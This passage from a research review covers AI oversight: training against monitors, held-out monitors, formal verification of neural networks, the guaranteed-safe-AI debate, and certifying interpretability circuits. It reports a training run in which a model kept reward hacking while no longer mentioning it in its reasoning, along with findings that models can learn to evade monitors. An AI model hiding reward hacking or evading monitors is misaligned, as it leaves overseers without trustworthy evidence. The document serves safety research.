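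The experiments were also small. The language models in the table have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the harmful-answer results come from one seed, and most of those runs lasted 50 updates. The Countdown figures average three seeds over 150 updates. Fel and colleagues say that longer training can degrade the original probe even when the scoring model is frozen, and they leave open the question of frontier-scale models. Earlier studies they cite show that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, so Fel and colleagues' mostly favourable results may not carry over to other settings.

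### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Developers use a model's written reasoning much as they use an internal measurement, though it isn't one, to find out what the model is doing before they see the result. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

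During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

If hacks rose in line with the signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting hacking terms would have seen a large apparent improvement while the problem was getting worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

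A penalty on written text normally reaches the optimiser only through the reward, so keeping gradients out of the score doesn't always protect the measure. Incentives probably explain the contrast with Countdown, where a model could get the full reward without cheating. In Google's run, hacking became more common despite the penalty, so it presumably still increased the reward, and leaving a few words out of the reasoning did little to hinder the model. A concept may also be harder to remove from the activations than from the text, because the model can need it to plan what it does.

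### What a silent monitor is worth after training

A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* uses a few probabilities to compare testing with a monitor and training on it. Suppose a developer could produce 100 models, of which 50 are sound, 40 have a fault that the monitor catches, and 10 have a fault that it misses. If the developer uses the monitor only as a test and discards the 40 that it catches, 10 of the remaining 60 models, or 17%, are faulty.

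If the developer trains against the monitor instead, all 100 models end up passing. Training may have repaired all 40 models the monitor used to catch, leaving 10% of the 100 faulty, or it may have hidden the fault in all 40, leaving 50% faulty. Training is the better choice only if it hides the fault in at most 6 of the 40. The monitor can't show which happened, because all 100 models pass in every case. A measure used in training is therefore no longer independent evidence about the result, even if the training worked.

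To tell whether training repaired the fault or hid it, the developer needs a held-out monitor, one that played no part in training or in choosing between models. If this monitor still detects the fault in many of the 100 models, training hid the fault. If it detects the fault in very few, that is evidence of repair, as long as it doesn't fail in the same cases as the monitor used in training. The file log in Countdown was a good held-out monitor because it recorded actions directly and nothing in training had rewarded the model for keeping it empty.

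Two monitors can fail together even if the developer trained on only one. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, reports that penalising a model for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in its final answer also removed the mention from its reasoning, even though nobody had penalised the reasoning. The omitted information was relevant to the task. Mistral's probes, which failed across most layers, are a similar case inside the network. A held-out monitor is therefore more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as logged actions, but the developer still has to test whether it works.

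A held-out monitor also becomes less independent with use. If the developer changes the rewards whenever the monitor reports a problem and continues until it reports none, the developer has partly selected the final model for passing that monitor. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary development already exerts indirect pressure of this kind. Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping some monitors for a single test at the end.

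*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a stricter safeguard. A company could train on interpretability tools, but it would have to run its safety evaluations on the version from before that training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available. The old version's monitors would still be independent, so its evaluation would still be informative. But the evaluation could not detect faults that arise later, and if the training did make the model safer, the company would get no credit for it.

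### Refitting needs labels that the developer can trust

New linear probes worked in all three language-model experiments, which suggests that a developer could refit the monitor after training. This requires correctly labelled examples of the concept. Labelling was easy in the experiments. In Countdown, a tool call either opened the forbidden file or didn't, and people or another model can usually recognise a harmful answer by reading it.

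Labels are harder to get for the faults that most need an internal monitor. If a developer labelled each solution from the end of Google's run by whether its reasoning admitted to a hack, more than a third of the hacks would be labelled "honest". A new reward-hacking probe trained on those labels would learn to treat unadmitted hacks as honest work, and it could still score well on a test labelled the same way.

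Examples labelled before the training began avoid this problem. They can show whether the trained model still recognises the old form of the behaviour, but they don't include any form that developed later. The developer can also instruct the trained model to deceive and use its answers as positive examples. These labels are correct, but the probe may learn to detect instructed deception, which the model might represent differently from deception it wasn't told to produce.

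## What a verifiable constraint requires

Even with perfect labels, a refitted monitor gives evidence only about the tested examples. A regulator needs a claim about every input of a certain kind, and a way to check that claim without trusting the developer.

### The parts of a constraint

A verifier has to settle whether any permitted input makes the network produce an unsafe output. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this as the general statement of the problem. If no such input exists, then

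$$S(f_\theta(x)) \ \text{ holds for every } x \in D,$$

where $D$ is the set of permitted inputs, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $S$ is the condition its output must meet. Before an outsider can rely on this, they need:

- a specification, which is a precise statement of what the model must or must not do ($S$) and on which inputs (the domain $D$)
- fixed weights, because a proof about one version of a model doesn't cover the version after the next training step
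- a sound verifier, which never approves a model that fails
- a certificate that other people can check against those weights
- a list of the assumptions that the proof relies on but doesn't establish.

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns "true". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Soundness matters more for a regulator, because an unsound verifier can approve a model that lacks the property, while an incomplete one can only fail to approve a model that has it.

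Certificates are useful because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that a program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The customer then has to trust only those 300 lines, whoever or whatever found the proof. If the property doesn't hold, the certificate is even simpler, since it is just an input that violates the property.

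Many verifiers for neural networks are used without such a certificate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual competition. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, but when tools disagree, the organisers accept a tool's claim to have proved a property unless a rival produces a valid counterexample. An outsider would therefore have to trust the verifier's code, which may contain bugs. To catch them, the competition includes problems with known answers and problems with hidden counterexamples. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

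Verification also depends on assumptions about rounding, which are easy to overlook. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes out as 0 instead of 1 in double-precision arithmetic. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so a network that satisfies a specification in their analysis could still narrowly violate it on a real machine. The 2026 competition treats a counterexample as decisive only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers don't count it as wrong to answer that the specification holds.

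### Three candidate constraints

| Constraint | Can anyone state it formally? | Is it what people want? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs stay within these bounds for all inputs in this box | Yes | Sometimes |
| This probe's score stays below a threshold | Yes | No, the score stands in for a concept |
| The model never helps a user do serious harm | Not yet | Yes |

A box is a set of inputs in which every number has a lowest and a highest permitted value. Boxes suit ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advice. A specification can require that a score stays below a limit for every input in a box. This requirement is close to what an engineer wants to know, because the inputs are physical quantities and the scores decide the advice. Meeting it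 doesn't prove that the aircraft won't collide, because that also depends on the pilots and the sensors.

The probe constraint is just as formal. For a probe with weights $v$ and constant $c$ that reads the activation $h_\theta(x)$, the claim is that $v \cdot h_\theta(x) + c < t$ for every $x$ in $D$. A verifier can treat the probe as one more layer of the network. The domain is harder to handle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model on chosen inputs may have to try every one. To avoid this, a verifier would need either a more structured domain or a method that analyses the weights.

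Even if someone obtained the proof, it would cover only the probe's score, and training can make that score stop tracking the concept. For the Mistral probe that came to rank harmful answers below safe ones, a proof that the score stays low would be correct but would give no assurance that the model's answers are safe.

People want the third constraint, but nobody knows how to write it down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Reasonable people also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may work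 in ordinary use but fail once an AI system optimises against it.

One of the competition's benchmarks, based on a dataset about harmful advice from medical chatbots, shows how far a formal version can fall short. The researchers took sentences of one class, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers. For each sentence, they found the smallest box containing its rewordings. The verifier has to show that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the right label. That is a precise claim about the classifier, but it doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produced the numbers, or the labels in the dataset.

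### Proof, statistical bound and monitor

Three kinds of evidence can support a safety claim. A proof covers every input in its domain, including untested ones. A statistical bound uses a sample to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. A monitor checks each case as it happens and raises an alarm if it detects a failure.

Suppose a developer runs a million independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about 3 in a million, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. But a rate of 3 in a million would still mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. That is excellent if each failure is a bad restaurant recommendation, but it may be far too many if each one could help someone build a biological weapon.

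Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without the test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Their main caution is that conditions may change. Other drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the old record then no longer applies. With language models, users search for inputs the tests missed. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and people got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is harder still when a model can recognise a test, because it may behave differently in use.

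Combining safeguards can give a stronger bound if their failures are independent. If two detectors each miss one in 1,000 dangerous cases, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. Independence needs its own evidence, because monitors can fail together, as the old probes on Mistral did.

A monitor can seem accurate and still be wrong in nearly all its alarms. Take one that catches 95% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, when one case in 10,000 is bad. In a million cases:

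- 100 are bad, of which it catches 95 and misses 5
- 999,900 are good, of which it flags 9,999
- it raises 10,094 alarms, and 95 of them, or 0.9%, are correct.

The monitor could still be useful, since reviewing about 10,000 flagged cases is much easier than reviewing a million. But a company that blocked every flagged user would block about 105 innocent users for each guilty one. The 95% is also an estimate from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on how closely those examples resemble the bad cases that occur in use.

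### Proving a property with interval bounds

Proofs about neural networks usually start with bounds on each neuron's value. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, which works forward through the network and gives every neuron a range that must contain its value. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative one. A ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

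Consider a small network with inputs $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a).$$

Both $a-b$ and $b-a$ lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, each term lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for $y$ is 0 to 2. But the two terms can't both be positive, so $y$ is the distance between $a$ and $b$, and its true maximum is 1. The interval method's bound is sound but loose because it treats the terms as if they could vary independently. If the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the specification holds.

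The slack grows when layers are stacked. Suppose two copies of this network, with separate inputs, feed their outputs into a third copy. Those outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the final output still has a maximum of 1. But the interval method gives each of them a range of 0 to 2, so it calculates differences between −2 and 2 and a final bound of 4. Each further layer doubles the bound, which reaches 1,024 after ten layers while the true maximum is still 1.

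A tighter method, CROWN, keeps track of how each bound depends on the original inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. For an $x$ between −1 and 1, the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. Applying this to both terms gives

$$y \le \frac{(a-b)+1}{2} + \frac{(b-a)+1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. In larger networks these lines also give loose bounds, so a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. Here it could treat $a \ge b$ and $a < b$ separately, since both ReLUs are linear within each case. Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so verifiers depend on good bounds to rule out most cases early.

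Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how much precision bounds lose when a verifier falls back on intervals. To save memory, they split networks that recognise handwritten digits across two processors and used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. Compared with ordinary CROWN, the lower bounds didn't change in the shallowest network, but were off by as much as 5.6 in a deeper one and 792 in the deepest. All the bounds were still sound, but one that is off by 792 is unlikely to prove anything useful.

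### How large a network verifiers can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its specifications allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values of one image. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. Verifiers attempted problems on networks of these sizes, but a tool may run out of time on a given problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof for an image classifier from a benchmark whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

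Transformers are harder to verify because attention involves more complicated functions than ReLUs. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of two vision transformers with two or three layers, a simplified form of normalisation and only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. The two transformers classify about 60% of images correctly, and the task is to prove that a classification doesn't change when each colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another benchmark, made up of image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, includes some vision transformers, but its networks take only five numbers as input.

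Parameter counts can mislead, though, because depth, layer type and domain size matter at least as much. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, so little slack could build up in the bounds. Even a proof about an image classifier typically covers only small changes to one picture, which is much narrower than a rule for everything a chatbot might write.

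### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

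Each component can be more or less rigorous. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10, with informal testing at level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read and understand at level 10. The programme therefore doesn't always require a proof that failure is impossible.

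A guarantee weakens as errors in the world model accumulate. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon$ = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% over 10 steps but 37% over 1,000.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, go further and propose that powerful hardware run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code and find the proofs, while people keep control of the specification. The deployed programs would generally not be neural networks.

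*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* argues that mathematical proof of safety is the only way to control an AI system more capable than people. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This doesn't establish that anyone can find a proof when the property holds, because the shortest one might be about as long as a check of every possible input. The argument also covers only the formal description of the computer, so an adversary can attack whatever that description leaves out.

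### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates this last point with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

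Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the programme's founding paper, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that guarantees apply to a model of the world, but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, showing that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is enough if the danger starts at 60. A second program can watch for departures from the model and switch to a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, so it doesn't have to rely on the model for long periods.

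The disagreement is clearest over machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating a human body for years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the sequence if so. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating the body. It would miss another danger Dickson mentions, which is sequences that someone inserts into human cells with gene-editing tools, because those don't need a viral protein to get in.

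In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro offers a simpler specification, under which the machine may synthesise only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This is easy to state and to check. The proof would establish that the machine follows the list, and the board would remain responsible for the list's safety. This seems the most practical of the proposals because it doesn't require a proof that the sequences are safe.

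In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers study the specific threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that with this one researchers at least write them down where others can examine them.

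Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. These could show a customer that a file of weights is unchanged, but the customer would still need hardware they trust to run it.

The two sides disagree less about language models than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of even a small language model "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees. She writes that the programme doesn't aim at guarantees about large models themselves, and that it suits chatbots poorly because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She sees power grids, supply chains and security-critical software as better candidates. Omohundro also doubts that current methods will work for transformers. He instead wants a gatekeeper,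 a small verified program that allows a model's proposed action only if the model supplies a valid proof that the action is safe.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI systems to argue that they are urgent. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old. Hatfield-Dodds's point about scope is harder to answer, because a gatekeeper can protect a DNA synthesiser but can't check ordinary advice to a user unless someone can specify which advice is safe.

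### What interpretability is for

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use interpretability to diagnose, improve and ultimately guarantee a system's trustworthiness. To guarantee it, an AI system would extract the algorithm a trained network has learned and rewrite it as code that a verifier can check. They expect little loss of performance because they think the strength of neural networks is in learning algorithms, not in running them. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify easily, so their plan depends on interpretability improving enough to replace the network with code that is easier to verify.

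Dalrymple and colleagues consider interpretability useful but optional. A verifier can check a proposed action against the specification without anyone understanding the model that proposed it. Understanding the model could still help people break it into parts whose failures are easier to estimate, or read its beliefs to enforce a rule against giving advice it believes is harmful. That rule would have the same weaknesses as truth probes.

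Developers who want to keep the network and prove something about its weights could use interpretability to make verification less work. Hadad and colleagues certify that a small circuit matches the whole network over a range of inputs. Researchers working on compact proofs use an explanation of how the network works to avoid checking every input.

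## Proving that a circuit matches the model

If a circuit explains a behaviour, the rest of the network should hardly matter for that behaviour. Researchers usually test whether the circuit is sufficient by replacing the output of every component outside it and comparing the modified model's output with the intact model's on a set of examples.

### Testing a circuit on examples

The replacement can be zero, the component's average over a dataset, its activation on a different input, or a constant found by training. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) calls the last three mean, resample and optimal ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages and scores a circuit's faithfulness as

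$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the average of some output measure over the examples. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ the circuit with everything else replaced, and $\emptyset$ the model with every component replaced. If the three averages are 4, 3.6 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9. But suppose the intact model scores 4 on each of two examples, and the circuit scores 6 on one and 2 on the other. Faithfulness is then 1, although the circuit is wrong both times.

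The result also depends on what replaces the original activations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that using zeros and using resampled activations led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did well when the replacements were average activations, but were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. Faithfulness measures only whether a circuit is sufficient, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score for whether it is necessary, based on how much the output changes when researchers replace the circuit's own activations.

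A perfect score on every example still proves nothing about the inputs in between. Take a model that computes

$$y = x + \text{ReLU}(100x - 50),$$

and a circuit that keeps only the first term. At $x$ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 the ReLU outputs 0, so the circuit matches the model exactly. At $x$ = 0.53 the ReLU outputs 3, and the model's answer is 3.53 while the circuit's is 0.53. No test at the first three points could have revealed this, because the missing component was inactive at all of them.

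### Agreement over a region

Hadad and colleagues replace the finite test with a proof over a continuous region. They define two kinds of agreement. In the first, the input varies and the replacement values stay fixed:

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of a chosen image}.$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model's score for the correct class, $f_C$ is the circuit's score with everything outside it set to zero, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed between the two scores. An image is within $\epsilon$ of another if no pixel value differs by more than $\epsilon$.

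In the second kind, the circuit's input is a fixed image $x$, and the replacement values can be any activations that the rest of the network would produce on some image $z$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The circuit's score must stay within $\delta$ of the model's score on $x$ for every such choice of values. This removes the arbitrary choice between zeros and averages as replacement values.

A verifier normally checks properties of a single network, but these statements compare two, so the researchers join the full model and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network. For the first kind of agreement, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier has to prove that their scores never differ by more than $\delta$. For the second, the full model receives $z$ and the circuit receives $x$. Extra connections carry the full model's activations into the places in the copy that the circuit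 leaves empty.

In the small example, the difference between the halves is ReLU(100$x$ − 50). For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.5, the ReLU's input lies between −10 and 0, so the difference is always 0 and the circuit passes even with $\delta = 0$. If the region extends to 0.53, the difference can reach 3, and the circuit fails for any $\delta$ below 3.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through components one at a time, from the last layers to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining network still agrees with the model.

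### Results on small vision models

Hadad and colleagues tried this on four image networks, each with fewer than 300,000 parameters. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft. The components were single neurons in the digit network. In the other three networks, they were convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search checking only the chosen images, then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits held over the region. The table gives the results for the first kind of agreement.

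| Network | Components | $\epsilon$ | $\delta$ | Average size, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

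The certified circuits all held, necessarily, because the search accepts only removals that the verifier has proved safe. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, and size alone doesn't explain why they held where some sampled circuits failed. For one roundabout sign, a sampled circuit of 35 filters failed, while a certified circuit of 26 passed. The sampled searches took less than a second.

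The comparison puts the sampled circuits at a disadvantage, because each was required to match the model on only three images of one class, far fewer than researchers would normally use, and a single mismatch anywhere in the region counts as a failure. The success rate also depends on the criterion for agreement. On MNIST, 73% of the sampled circuits met the criterion that the correct digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, but only 6% met the criterion that all ten scores stay within 4 of the model's.

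The regions are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so the region around each traffic sign contains no other image that a standard file could store. Larger regions need larger circuits. When $\epsilon$ for the digits rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. A circuit that includes 85% of the network explains little.

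The second kind of agreement held for 38% to 58% of circuits found with zeros and 33% to 63% of those found with averages. These rates exclude circuits on which the verifier ran out of time, including 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits. With a much stricter tolerance of 0.1, certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took 90 minutes, and the circuit kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

This second test becomes easier as the region shrinks, because the replacement values approach the activations the model would have had anyway. On the digits, certified circuits averaged 23.2 neurons at a radius of 0.05 and 11.3 at 0.005. In one run of a combined test, which varied the image and the replacement values together, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed. A certificate of this kind therefore shows that the rest of the network can vary a little without affecting the score, but not that it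 is irrelevant.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

People want small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component $v_1$ passes on $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both pass on $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Component $v_6$ outputs $x_2 \oplus x_2$, which is always 0.

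Equal bits cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The table shows what each meaning requires of a circuit that also always outputs $x_2$, and how many agreement checks a search might need on the 34-neuron digit network.

| Meaning | Requirement | Example | Checks for 34 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks it | all six | about 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | up to 595 |
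| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | 34, under a condition given below |
| Cardinally minimal | No other matching circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ | up to 17 billion by trying every subset |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, $v_1$ to $v_5$, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

A quasi-minimal circuit takes few checks to find. The full network matches the model and the empty circuit doesn't, so if the search removes components in a fixed order, the match must break at some point, and binary search can find such a point. Finding a locally minimal circuit requires repeated passes over the remaining components. The result can still contain a redundant group, such as $v_2$ and $v_3$ in the example. Removing only one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works alone.

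A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components can never break a matching circuit. The XOR network violates this condition because $v_1$ alone matches the model, but adding $v_2$ breaks the match. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for circuits that must satisfy both kinds of agreement together. Their proof assumes that the replacement values cover at least the same region as the inputs, and that any mixture of activations from two inputs in that region could also come from one input. The second assumption is demanding because a real network may never produce such a mixture.

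The smallest matching circuit can be found by identifying groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Under the same condition, every matching circuit must contain at least one member of each such group, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest circuit. Checking only groups of up to three among 34 neurons already takes as many as 6,579 verifier calls. If the set obtained from these groups passes verification, it is provably the smallest circuit. Otherwise, the smallest circuit has at least as many components as that set.

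### Why the search is hard in general

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for multi-layer perceptrons, finding a circuit of at most a given size that matches the model on a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Finding a circuit that matches the model on all inputs belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a disagreement on every input.

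Keeping the network shallow doesn't help, and neither does accepting a circuit guaranteed to be close to the minimum size. The exception is quasi-minimal circuits, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing search methods, which discard one component at a time, mostly find circuits of this kind. This would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on inputs other than the examples used to find them.

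These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results apply to transformers when researchers look for circuits of individual neurons, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons.

A regulator doesn't need the smallest circuit, which is hard to find, because a certificate that a circuit agrees with the model is just as valid if the circuit has superfluous parts. But proving agreement over a region of inputs still requires a verifier, and verification is also NP-hard for ReLU networks in the worst case.

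### More than one correct explanation

Different circuits can match a model exactly and still explain its behaviour in different ways. In the XOR network, $v_1$ alone copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_4$ combine $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_2$ to recover $x_2$. Both circuits give the correct output on all four inputs, but they describe different algorithms.

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several explanations can also fit the same trained network. They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Méloux's team found several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the causal structure of the same network. The problem arises whether researchers start from a circuit and then interpret it or start from an algorithm and look for it in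 the network.

Larger models can also have alternative circuits for the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can both be faithful to it. A large network has so many subsets of components that the contributions of some very different subsets add up to nearly the same total, and if the model's top answer has a clear lead, the small difference doesn't change it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that, in language models from three families, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

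Verifying a constraint on outputs doesn't require finding the single correct explanation of the model. Suppose a model's score must never exceed 10 on a stated set of inputs. If a verifier proves that, on all of those inputs, a circuit's score is at most 8 and within 2 of the model's score, then the model's score never exceeds 10 on them. Any other circuit with the same two proofs would support the same conclusion.

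The choice matters once someone changes the model or uses inputs other than those stated. A developer who believes the $v_1$ explanation would expect deleting $v_2$ from the XOR network to be harmless, but the output changes from $x_2$ to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Similarly, someone who monitors one circuit could miss a behaviour that the model produces through another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which considers circuits submitted as audit evidence, found that different defensible choices of method produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor would therefore need to know which inputs and replacement values a circuit is based on before relying on it.

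An explanation of a small model would save work if it also applied to a larger one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without stating what it is. They alter components outside each model's circuit to produce variants that should work the same way, then check whether the two models' activations differ more from each other than from those of their own variants. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, similarity averaged 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. A researcher could use a high score to choose which explanation to try first, but the score is a statistical comparison, and the larger model would still need its own proof.

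### What the certificate establishes

For the digit network, a certificate of the first kind proves a bound on the circuit's score for the correct digit. With these weights, and with everything outside the circuit set to zero, that score stays within 2 of the model's on every image within 0.01 of any of three chosen images. A gap of 2 changes the odds of one digit against another by a factor of about 7. The main test doesn't restrict the other nine scores, so the circuit may even choose a different digit from the model.

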